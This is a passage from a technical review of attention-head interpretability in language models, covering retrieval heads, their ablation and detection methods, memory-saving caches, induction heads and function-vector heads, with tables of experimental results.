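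Between 3% and 6% of heads passed. The threshold is low, since a head passes if it copies, on average, slightly more than one token of a ten-token needle. Fewer than 1% of heads scored above 0.5, and 45% to 73% never copied a needle token. In a version of Llama 2 7B extended to 80,000 tokens, 12 heads copied at least one token in every context tested, while others responded only to particular content.

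Disabling the 20 highest-scoring heads in that model, about 2% of the total, reduced needle accuracy to 63.6%, compared with 94.7% when 20 random heads were disabled. Accuracy fell below 50% once more than 50 retrieval heads were disabled. The model first left out parts of the needle and then began to invent answers, such as going to the beach instead of eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. When it invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the text, as would be expected if they had found no match.

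Retrieval heads also matter outside needle tests. In Mistral 7B Instruct, disabling 50 retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2%, and disabling 100 lowered them by 23.1%, while disabling random heads had little effect. Disabling retrieval heads also hurt performance on math word problems when the model reasoned step by step, because it has to keep going back to the question for the numbers. In one example, the model made up the clothing prices it was supposed to add.

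Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads matter much less when a model answers without written reasoning. Their results on MMLU, a general knowledge test, support this, but their mathematics results can't, because without written reasoning the model solved fewer than 3% of the problems whichever heads they disabled.

### Before and after context extension

Wu and colleagues also claimed that retrieval heads form during ordinary training on short texts and that context extension reuses them. They based this on comparisons between finished models. The heads' scores in Llama 2 7B and its 80,000-token version had a correlation of 0.84, while correlations between model families were below 0.1.

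In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked retrieval heads while extending the context window of Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They trained the model on 200 billion tokens and ranked its heads at six points during training. Of the 30 highest-scoring heads, 24 stayed in the top 30 over the first 20 billion tokens, and 28 or 29 did so between later checkpoints. They compared only neighbouring checkpoints, but these figures imply that at least 17 of the original 30 were still in the top 30 at the end. Both the number of retrieval heads and their average scores rose.

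That model could already read 32,000 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about heads that form on short texts. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) ran a better test in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. They trained small models on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of 262,144, using three head sizes and three runs of each. Almost every retrieval head they found before the extension was still one afterwards. Some new heads passed the threshold, most of them in the models with the smallest head size, where the average count rose from 4 to 7.

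The claim has held up well for the strongest heads, although extension also strengthens weaker ones. Retrieval heads may not account for everything a model gains from long-context training. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), the number of retrieval heads rose from 10 to 13 or 14 early in training, but the retrieval-head scores did not reflect all of the later improvement in the model's behaviour.

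*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) tests whether the heads found in short texts are the ones that matter in long texts, using models that read both text and images. The sets of heads found at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens partly differed, but disabling those found at 8,000 tokens still reduced accuracy on texts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens to 9.1% for retrieving text and to zero for retrieving images.

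### Disabling 87 heads in OLMo 2

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) reports the cleanest ablation result. The open model OLMo-2-7B had to reproduce exactly a random five-character passphrase placed in a text of up to 4,096 tokens. Disabling the model's 87 detected retrieval heads lowered its accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while disabling 87 other heads chosen at random left it at 1.00.

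A model that had broken down completely would also score zero. The test with random heads shows that OLMo 2 can lose 87 heads without breaking down, but not that its other abilities survive the loss of these particular heads. Qwen2.5-7B depended less on its detected heads. Disabling all 58 lowered accuracy only to 0.58, so other heads must still have been able to retrieve the passphrase.

Bayram used a simpler score than Wu and colleagues did, counting how often a head's highest attention weight falls anywhere in the needle when the model is about to answer. Which heads count as retrieval heads depends heavily on the scoring method. In Qwen2.5-7B, a stricter score based on copying shared only 22% of its heads with the simpler one. The numbers of retrieval heads are also hard to reconcile across OLMo 2's training. They stayed around 100 for the first two trillion tokens and then rose to between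 300 and 449, yet the released model has only 87.

The study also tested whether a larger RoPE base prevents retrieval heads from forming, and found no sign that it does. Llama 2 7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads, and Llama 3.1 8B, with a base of 500,000, had 47. However, the two models also differ in many other ways.

### The slow pairs inside retrieval heads

Chiang and Yogatama were the first to use an intervention to show whether retrieval heads depend on the fast or the slow rotary pairs. They asked three models questions, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They then masked the fastest or slowest dimensions in heads that put more than half of their attention on the documents and instructions. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

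| Model | Unmodified | 32 fastest of 128 masked | 32 slowest masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 53.4 | 15.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7 | 56.5 | 0.6 |

Bayram tested the idea again with more controls, using the 30 highest-scoring heads in OLMo 2 and 200 texts of 4,096 tokens. Zeroing the slowest-rotating dimensions did far more damage than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions.

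| Dimensions zeroed per head | Accuracy, slowest dimensions | Accuracy, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads from the same layers had no effect on accuracy. In the retrieval heads, the same change raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9%, so the damage was mostly to retrieval, but in Qwen2.5-7B it raised perplexity by 10%. These checks zeroed 16 dimensions, whereas accuracy collapses at 32.

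Retrieval is more likely to need the slow dimensions for matching the content of the question with that of the needle than for encoding position over long distances, which is Bayram's explanation. At the lengths tested, these dimensions carry very little information about position. The 32 slowest form 16 pairs, and with OLMo 2's base of 500,000, even the fastest of these pairs turns by only 0.22 radians over 4,096 tokens. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues had already suspected that slow pairs match content.

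One of Chiang and Yogatama's results fits this reading. When they masked the 16 slowest dimensions in Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% if the answer was in the first document, but didn't fall if it was in the last one, next to the question. Faster pairs can also match content at short distances, because they haven't turned far. Pair 32 turns about as far over 150 tokens as pair 48 does over 4,096.

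The slow dimensions mattered in all five models Bayram tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, but the size of the effect depended on how many heads the intervention covered. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing these dimensions in 30% of the detected heads lowered accuracy by 0.045, and zeroing them in all the detected heads lowered it by 0.975. An experiment on too few heads could therefore easily miss the effect.

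Most of these tests used 4,096 tokens. The longest, a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, used 8,192 tokens, which is less than 1% of a million-token context window. Accuracy in that run fell to 0.22, from 0.28 at the shorter length. Every test was a needle test. Bayram worked alone, so no second researcher has checked the code and the statistics yet.

### A full cache for some heads only

If only some heads need distant text, the software can discard most of the other heads' keys and values. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) does this, but it defines retrieval heads differently. It counts a head as a retrieval head if limiting its attention to attention sinks and recent tokens significantly changes the model's output. Unlike the copying score, this test directly measures the head's effect on the model, including the effect of its values.

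To find these heads, they give each one a gate α between zero and one and replace its output with

α × (output with full attention) + (1 − α) × (output with sinks and recent tokens only)

The model then has to repeat ten random passkeys hidden in a long text. Training adjusts only the gates, keeping the model's final vectors close to those of the unmodified model while a penalty pushes the gates towards zero. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the largest gates keep a full cache, and the others keep only the sinks and at most a few hundred recent tokens.

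Llama 2 7B needed a full cache for 25% of its heads and Llama 3 8B for 50%. With these settings, both scored about as well as with full attention on needle tests and on most of LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. The needle tests for Llama 3 went up to about a million tokens. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 for Llama 2 and 1.67 for Llama 3, and generation was up to 2.18 and 1.50 times faster.

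Xiao and colleagues also fit 3.3 million tokens into the memory of a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor by storing Llama 3's parameters and cache at lower precision. This figure measures memory capacity, not how well the model retrieves information at that length.

### Training against a disabled copy

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) use retrieval heads to improve a model. They disable the retrieval heads in a copy of the model and have both versions answer the same prompts. They then train the original with direct preference optimization to make its own answers more likely relative to the copy's. The original's answer is always the preferred one, so the method needs no human or AI judge.

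To check whether the choice of heads matters, they also trained models against copies with other heads disabled. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, at 128,000 tokens.

| Heads disabled in the copy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Random heads, excluding retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
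| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

Llama gained 2.28 points, but disabling heads that were not retrieval heads produced about a third of that gain. For Qwen3, disabling random heads worked slightly better at this length than disabling retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads, so the remaining heads compensate and the copy's answers are not much worse.

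The training prompts averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495, so the gains at 128,000 tokens did not come from training on long texts. Llama improved most at citing sources (from 3.09 to 5.25) and at ranking passages by relevance (from 13.73 to 18.16). Its score on synthetic recall, the task closest to copying a needle, was already 95.13 and hardly changed.

### Fewer, wider heads

Tokui and colleagues asked whether a model retrieves better with many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They kept the total width of all heads fixed, so the number of attention parameters and the size of the key-value cache stayed the same. Three of every four layers attended only to the latest 512 tokens, and they varied the number and width of heads only in the remaining layers, which attended to the whole text. The table shows averages over three runs for models with 0.6 billion parameters. The RULER scores are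 also averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Heads per layer × dimension | RULER score | Retrieval heads | Share of full-attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 128 | 31.3 | 7.0 | 7% |
| 8 × 256 | 35.5 | 8.3 | 17% |
| 4 × 512 | 41.2 | 6.3 | 26% |

The number of retrieval heads hardly depended on head width, so retrieval heads held a larger share of the attention parameters in models with wider heads. Scores varied a lot between runs, and the 10-point gap between the narrowest and widest heads is less than twice its standard error. The gap was larger in models with three billion parameters (35.9, 36.7 and 50.9), but each score comes from a single run. Widening only the queries and keys helped more than widening only the values, which suggests that finding the right token is harder than copying it.

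In another experiment, Tokui and colleagues froze the query, key, value and output matrices during long-context training. Models with the narrowest heads gained nothing, those with medium heads gained 4.0 points and those with the widest gained 7.4. Also training these matrices added only about two points at every width. Much of the advantage of wide heads therefore comes from changes elsewhere in the network, which alter the vectors that the heads read.

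### Necessary heads and complete explanations

The ablations show that models need their retrieval heads to pass needle tests. The title of the paper by Wu and colleagues makes the stronger claim that these heads explain why a model stays faithful to a long text. For that claim to be true, the list of heads would have to be reasonably complete, and copying would have to be a good description of what they do.

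An experimenter can test whether a list of retrieval heads is complete by cutting every other head off from distant text and seeing whether the listed heads are enough. DuoAttention comes close to this test. It keeps a full cache for 25% to 50% of heads, while only 3% to 6% pass the copying test. Part of the difference in Llama 3 arises because heads share keys and values in groups of four, so all four keep a full cache if any one needs it. Grouping doesn't explain the whole difference, because if 5% of heads were retrieval heads scattered at random, only about 19% of groups would contain one. Llama 2 7B has no such groups and still needed a full cache for 25% of heads. Xiao and colleagues chose these shares to preserve accuracy on many tasks, so a simple needle test might need fewer heads with a full cache.

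Bayram's two ways of detecting heads also suggest that the lists are incomplete, because each seems to miss heads that retrieval needs. In one comparison in Qwen2.5-7B, the two sets of heads overlapped by only 14%, yet zeroing the slow dimensions in either set almost eliminated retrieval.

The heads that copy also change from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 13 heads copied at a typical step in Llama 3.1 8B, but 238 of its 1,024 heads copied at least once. Disabling the heads that were copying at each step did more damage than disabling the same number from a fixed list. This is partly expected, because the method identifies the heads pointing at the right token before disabling them. When Lin and colleagues disabled some of the copying heads, others started copying, including several from the fixed list, but accuracy still fell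 to zero by the time 20 were disabled.

Copying is probably also too narrow a description of what these heads do. Wu and colleagues note that the heads are also active when a model paraphrases, and give examples in which a model without these heads can't paraphrase a sentence about an invented lake. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studies retrieval heads in counting tasks, with separate scores for those that gather information broadly and those that fetch one particular item. A needle test can't reveal such differences, because the correct answer is always a copy.

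A retrieval head also depends on earlier layers to produce a query that matches the needle. In BlockSearch, the relevant document's score fell mainly because the query changed, and in the frozen models retrieval improved without any change to the attention matrices. If an earlier component that builds the query fails, the retrieval head will miss the needle even though the head itself is working normally. Patching in only the query from a successful run would distinguish this failure from a fault in the head.

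## Heads that retrieve by meaning

In the NoLiMa example about Yuki and the Eiffel Tower, the question is which character has been to France. A head can help by attending to "Eiffel Tower" and writing "Yuki", because earlier heads have carried information about Yuki forward to the later words of the sentence. This does not count toward the head's copying score, because the token the head attends to is not the token the model outputs.

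Gema and colleagues found that the best head's copying score averaged 0.97 on ordinary needle tests but only 0.03 on NoLiMa. Models still answer some NoLiMa questions correctly, so some heads must be retrieving the information in a way the score doesn't measure.

### Attention from the question and from the answer

Two detectors from 2025 drop the requirement that the tokens match. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* looks for heads whose attention goes from the question to the relevant documents. A head's score on one example is

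(1/|q|) × (sum of A_i,j over all question tokens i and all relevant tokens j)

where |q| is the number of tokens in the question and A_i,j is the weight that position i gives to token j. If the question's tokens put 30% of their weight on the right document on average, the head scores 0.3. The final score is an average over many examples, which need labels for the relevant documents but no answers.

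A few months earlier, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, had defined contextual heads with almost the same formula, but averaged over the tokens of the model's answer instead of the question. This difference may matter. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compared similar scores in models that read images and found that disabling the top 20 heads hurt performance most when the score was computed from the answer.

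Query-focused heads seem to matter more for retrieval than copying heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail needle tests almost completely. Disabling the top 32 copying heads did much less harm, even though those heads were chosen using a needle test and the query-focused heads were chosen using 70 questions about long chat histories. The two top-32 lists shared only 8 heads, compared with about 1 expected by chance. The top-64 lists shared 32, compared with about 4 expected by chance, so the top-32 lists differ partly because the two methods rank some of the same heads differently.

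Most of the improvement comes from the formula rather than the more realistic examples. The paper ranked search results by how much attention each document received from 16 heads. Copying heads scored 43.4 on a standard measure of ranking quality, query-focused heads found on the same needle test scored 46.8, and those found on real search questions scored 47.5. But this test favours heads chosen for their attention to documents, so the ablation is better evidence that the model uses these heads.

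The heads also transfer to longer texts. On questions about chat histories at 128,000 tokens, heads found at 32,000 tokens retrieved nearly as well as heads found at 128,000 (85.2 against 85.6). On search questions, the heads found at 32,000 tokens did somewhat worse (63.9 against 67.2).

### Turning contextual heads up and down

Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on questions that each came with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. Only 37 of the model's 672 heads put, on average, more than 10% of their attention on the relevant document. Among questions the model could answer from that document alone, the top head put 29% of its attention on the document when the model answered correctly and 11% when it answered wrongly.

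To test whether this attention affects the answer, they replaced π, the share of a head's attention that goes to the relevant document, with π^τ and rescaled the head's other weights so that all of them still summed to 1. With τ = 0.1, a share of 0.2 becomes 0.85, and with τ = 1,000 it becomes practically zero. The table shows the effect of changing 20 contextual heads.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
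| 20 documents, unmodified model | 59% |
| More attention to the relevant document | 92% |
| Almost no attention to the relevant document | 32% |
| Prompt with only the relevant document | 85% |
| Prompt without the relevant document | 28% |

Preventing 20 heads from attending to the document removed most of the benefit of including it in the prompt. A milder increase in attention, applied to fewer than 20 random heads, improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Contextual heads therefore strongly influence which document the model uses.

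This intervention requires knowing which document is relevant. Zhu and colleagues also trained fixed vectors that can be added to the queries and keys of these heads without knowing this. The vectors raised accuracy from 59.4% to at most 67.1%. The extra attention to the relevant document came mainly from the attention sink, and attention to irrelevant documents stayed the same or rose slightly, which fits the account of sinks as gates.

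### Measuring what a head writes

Both scores still measure only where a head reads. Logit-Contribution Scoring, the method of Gema and colleagues, also includes what the head writes. For each token j in the text, it computes

φ_j = a_j × (v_j W_O · u)

where a_j is the head's attention weight on the token, v_j is the token's value vector and u is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the correct answer. With a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens, the head's score is

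(sum of φ_j in the needle) − n/(N − n) × (sum of φ_j elsewhere)

averaged over all the steps at which the model writes a correct answer token. The second term is the contribution from an average stretch of other text as long as the needle. Subtracting it lowers the score of heads that favour the answer wherever they read, for example because the name is common.

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers for a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle mentions Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki, and the answer is again "Yuki". The head gives "Kiasma" a weight of 0.08, but this adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". The whole needle adds 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens. Subtracting this average from 4.7 gives a score of 4.47.

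In this example, the rest of the text contributes more than twelve times as much to the logit as the needle does, yet the score subtracts only 0.23. A high score means the needle contributes much more per token than other text, but it doesn't mean the needle provides most of the head's output. The difference would matter more in a longer text, where the needle is a smaller share of the tokens.

### What the ablations show

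Gema and colleagues compared detectors by ablating the 50 heads each one ranked highest. The table gives Qwen3-8B's answer-overlap scores on NoLiMa.

| How the heads were chosen | Score after ablation |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Copying score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copying score on an ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

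The method in the fourth row uses the same subtraction as Logit-Contribution Scoring but leaves out what the head writes. It accounts for about half of the improvement over the copying heads from the ordinary needle test, so a large part of the gain comes from no longer requiring matching tokens. Gema and colleagues did not test query-focused heads, which might have done about as well as the heads in that row.

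Measuring the output helped in some models but not in others. In Qwen3-32B, ablating the 50 heads ranked highest by the full method left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for the 50 ranked highest by attention alone. The two methods gave comparable results in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, the heads found by attention alone mattered more. Ablating 20 of them left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the full method. This may be because the full method counts only a head's direct path to the output. Correcting for this narrowed the gap when many heads were ablated, but removing the highest-ranked heads then did less damage, so this limitation doesn't fully explain the Gemma result.

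The ablations also lowered accuracy on tasks not used to choose the heads. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. But in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, removing copying heads lowered MuSiQue accuracy more than removing the heads that retrieve by meaning.

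One objection to the NoLiMa result is that the method selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so removing them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, and performance hardly changed. They argue that these heads also write strongly towards the answer, but from text outside the needle.

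This control is weaker than it looks because a head can also get a negative score by writing against the correct answer when it reads the needle, as the paper's derivation shows. Removing such a head should not hurt performance. A better control would use only heads that raise the answer's logit from outside the needle. The MuSiQue and BABILong results are stronger evidence against the objection. The model's intact recall of well-known facts is also stronger evidence, since recall too requires raising an answer's logit.

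The NoLiMa ablations used texts of at most 5,000 tokens, no longer than those in which the heads were found. No one has tested whether the same heads retrieve by meaning in a text of 100,000 tokens.

### Different heads for different tokens

All these detectors average over many examples to produce a fixed list of heads, but the heads that copy change from token to token. Lin and colleagues measured this change by comparing sets of heads, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one.

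| Model | Heads copying per step | Overlap with the next step | Overlap with the fixed top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 mini | 6.1 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

An overlap of 0.28 between two sets of 13 heads means they share about 6. Some of this turnover may come from the strict definition of copying. If a head's weight on the needle falls from 0.41 to 0.39 while its weight on the sink stays at 0.40, the head no longer counts as copying, although its output has hardly changed.

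That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared with a graded score. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Lin and colleagues measured what share of each head's attention went to the relevant facts, excluding the sink and nearby tokens. Different heads were still most active at different stages of the answer.

Lin and colleagues also found that the model's final vector at one step predicts which heads will copy later. The strongest correlations were 0.966 for the same step and 0.915 for two steps ahead. They see this as a sign of internal planning, but the final vector may only indicate that copying is under way. The needle was a long random string, so a model in the middle of copying it will almost certainly still be copying two tokens later.

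One experiment tested whether it helps to choose new heads at each step, using five heads to select which parts of a text the model could see. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.9 with heads predicted anew at each step and 51.0 with a fixed list. Llama 3.2 3B did better with the fixed list (53.9 against 49.9), and the difference was less than two points in the other three models. A fixed list is therefore often good enough for finding relevant text, even though the most active heads keep changing.

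### Using retrieval heads during generation

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, use a fixed list of query-focused heads to direct the attention of the whole model. Before generating each token, their method DySCO does the following:

1. It runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention weights of the query-focused heads, partly carrying over the average from the previous step.
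2. It selects the tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
3. It runs the full model with ln β added to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, where β is a constant above 1.

The last step multiplies the odds of attending to the selected tokens by β. With β = 3, tokens that held 10% of a head's attention get 25%. This counteracts dilution, which lowers the same odds.

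The motivation comes from a task in which the model must follow a path through a long list of connections. As the text grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5% at most steps, but the attention they gave it fell sharply. Ye and colleagues conclude that the heads still find the right text but their signal becomes diluted.

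The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the top 5% contains 5 connections in a list of 100 but 50 in a list of 1,000. A head could keep the right connection in the top 5% while ranking many more wrong ones above it, which would be a failure of search as well as dilution.

The next table shows the percentage of whole paths that the models followed correctly. Uniform sharpening multiplies all attention scores by a factor tuned for each text length.

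| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 67 | 32 | 21 |
| With uniform sharpening | 82 | 68 | 40 | 19 |
| With DySCO | 79 | 71 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| With uniform sharpening | 59 | 46 | 25 | 2 |
| With DySCO | 65 | 51 | 33 | 2 |

DySCO usually helped more than uniform sharpening, so the query-focused heads provide information about which tokens to favour. The smaller model's result at 32,000 tokens is weak evidence either way, because even a large improvement in accuracy per step would add little to the share of paths completed. With four steps to a path, a model that gets each step right 20% of the time completes 0.2% of paths, and one that gets each step right 35% of the time completes 1.5%.

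DySCO also helped on more realistic tasks. At 128,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, by 6.7 points over YaRN alone. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 43.4% to 51.2%. Using random heads instead of query-focused ones still raised it to 47.0%, so almost half of the gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads. The choice mattered much more on the path task at 16,000 tokens, where random heads raised accuracy from 19% to only 20%, while query-focused heads raised it to 33%.

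Updating the selected tokens at every step was also important. When Ye and colleagues chose the tokens once and kept them, accuracy was 47.5% on LongBench v2 and 23% on the path task. Both versions used the same heads. A fixed set of heads can therefore select different information as the answer progresses, because the heads' queries change with every token.

### A kind of component or a result of measurement

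Gema and colleagues compared their ten highest-scoring retrieval heads with the ten heads that had the largest effect in activation patching. The two lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. This is far more than chance, which would give about 0.1 for Qwen3-8B, but it is low for two methods that both try to measure a head's effect on the answer. If retrieval heads were a distinct kind of component, different detectors should find mostly the same ones.

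The limits of each method could explain this. Patching one head at a time can miss a head if other heads do the same thing, while Logit-Contribution Scoring misses indirect effects. Gema and colleagues therefore claim only that their top heads are important as a group, not that each one is necessary.

Random variation in the examples is not the main reason that detectors disagree. Each detector can give consistent results and still measure something different from the others. On separate samples of questions, the query-focused method selected sets of 64 heads that shared at least 50. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), which rewards attention to relevant documents and penalises attention to irrelevant ones, found six of the same eight heads across questions about medicine, finance and general facts.

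Some detectors may be finding different stages of retrieval. In Qwen3-8B, the query-focused heads are in layers 17 to 20, while the top ten heads by logit contribution are in layers 29 to 34. The earlier heads may find the relevant passage and the later ones may turn it into an answer. This fits the finding that the contrastive method ranked documents almost as well without the last half of the layers in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Logit-Contribution Scoring may favour late layers because it measures the direct path to the output, but activation patching also placed its top heads in late layers. Ablating the earlier heads and checking whether the later ones still attend to the needle would test the two-stage explanation.

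Heads can also specialise by task. In the counting tasks of *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, disabling the heads that fetch the next item impaired fetching more than disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers, so the heads' location in the network doesn't alone explain the effect.

The best evidence that heads that retrieve by meaning are a real category comes from models that read images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored the heads in four such models as pointers and as writers. Pointer heads attend to the image that a question is about, and writer heads produce an output from which a small trained network can identify that image. Between 35 and 47 of the top 100 heads on one score were also in the top 100 on the other. Disabling these shared heads had the most consistent effect on the models' answers, while disabling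 heads that ranked highly on only one score often had little more effect than disabling random heads.

Pointer heads also appeared in nearly the same positions in models built on the same language model. The two eight-billion-parameter models shared 86 of their top 100 heads, despite different image encoders and training data. These positions seem to be a stable property of the underlying language model, which is hard to explain if the heads are only an artifact of the scoring method.

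For now, "retrieval head" mostly means a head that a particular test has picked out, so the term is clear only if the test is named. The choice of test matters for software that saves memory by keeping distant text only for retrieval heads. A cache that uses Logit-Contribution Scoring to choose those heads could discard text that the middle-layer heads need to find the passage. Gema and colleagues recommend combining several detectors for this reason, although they have not yet tested such a cache.

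## Induction heads and related in-context circuits

An induction head continues patterns in any text that repeats itself. Given a sequence A B … A, the head attends from the second A to B, the token that followed the first A, and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Detecting a retrieval head, by contrast, requires a known answer span so that a researcher can check whether the head attends to it.

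### Two heads in different layers

A single head can't follow this rule using only the tokens' initial vectors. The initial vector at B contains no information about the token before it, so a query from the second A has nothing to match there. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

Suppose the text is "Yuki Mori phoned Omar because Yuki" and each word is one token. The circuit then works in three steps:

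1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. The vector at "Mori" now carries a mark that means "comes after Yuki".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Yuki" produces a query that matches this mark.
3. The induction head reads from "Mori", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Mori".

| Token | Mark added by the previous-token head | Match for the query at the second "Yuki" |
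|---|---|---|
| Yuki | None | No |
| Mori | Comes after "Yuki" | Yes |
| phoned | Comes after "Mori" | No |
| Omar | Comes after "phoned" | No |
| because | Comes after "Omar" | No |
| Yuki | Comes after "because" | No |

In the notation used earlier, let u_j be the mark that the previous-token head adds at position j. Leaving aside rescaling and position encoding, the induction head's score for position j is

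x_t W_Q W_Kᵀ (x_j + u_j)ᵀ / √d

In an induction head, the x_j part matters little, and the u_j part is large when the token before position j matches the current token. The rule doesn't rely on memorised word pairs, so it also works on random tokens. If no earlier token matches, the head attends to the attention sink.

The previous-token head always reads one token back, but the induction head may have to find its match hundreds of thousands of tokens away. Dilution and the rotation of slow pairs can therefore disrupt only the induction head's step.

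*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that came after earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so the model can use only the repetition.

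One head can be both an induction head and a retrieval head. If a model is copying the needle "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and has just written "lives", an induction head attends to "next", which is a hit under Wu and colleagues' copying score. But literal induction needs a repeated token to start from, so it can't find the needle if the question shares no words with it, as in NoLiMa.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

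Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in 2021, in two-layer models without feed-forward blocks. One-layer models had none. A year later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in models of every size. In-context learning means using information in the prompt to improve predictions without changing the parameters. The team measured it as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text.

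"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) follows 34 models through training and reports more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and most of its in-context learning appeared, measured by how much lower the loss was at token 500 than at token 50. When a change to the architecture shifted the time at which induction heads formed, the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. In small models, disabling the induction heads after training greatly reduced in-context learning.

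Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for two claims:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim about large models is the weak point. Anything else that forms in the same phase of training could also cause the improvement in in-context learning, and a change of architecture can affect more than the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect, but many later descriptions dropped these qualifications. Their measure of in-context learning also stops at 500 tokens.

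### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" also means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. If a prompt lists "hot, cold", "tall, short" and eight more such pairs, followed by "early", a model should answer "late". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads are responsible for this too, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

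As an alternative, they considered function-vector heads, which other researchers had described in 2023. To score a head, the experimenter averages its output over many correct prompts for one task, then shuffles the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and replaces the head's output with the saved average. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

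An average over many prompts can't contain the answer to one particular prompt, so a head with a high score must supply something common to the whole task, such as "give the opposite". An induction head's output depends on the token it reads, and averaging mostly destroys that information.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still correlated, and function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads. Ablating induction heads can therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors. To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and did the same for the top 2% of induction heads when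 they ablated function-vector heads.

With this control, ablating induction heads in models above one billion parameters hurt accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still hurt accuracy badly. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had about the same effect.

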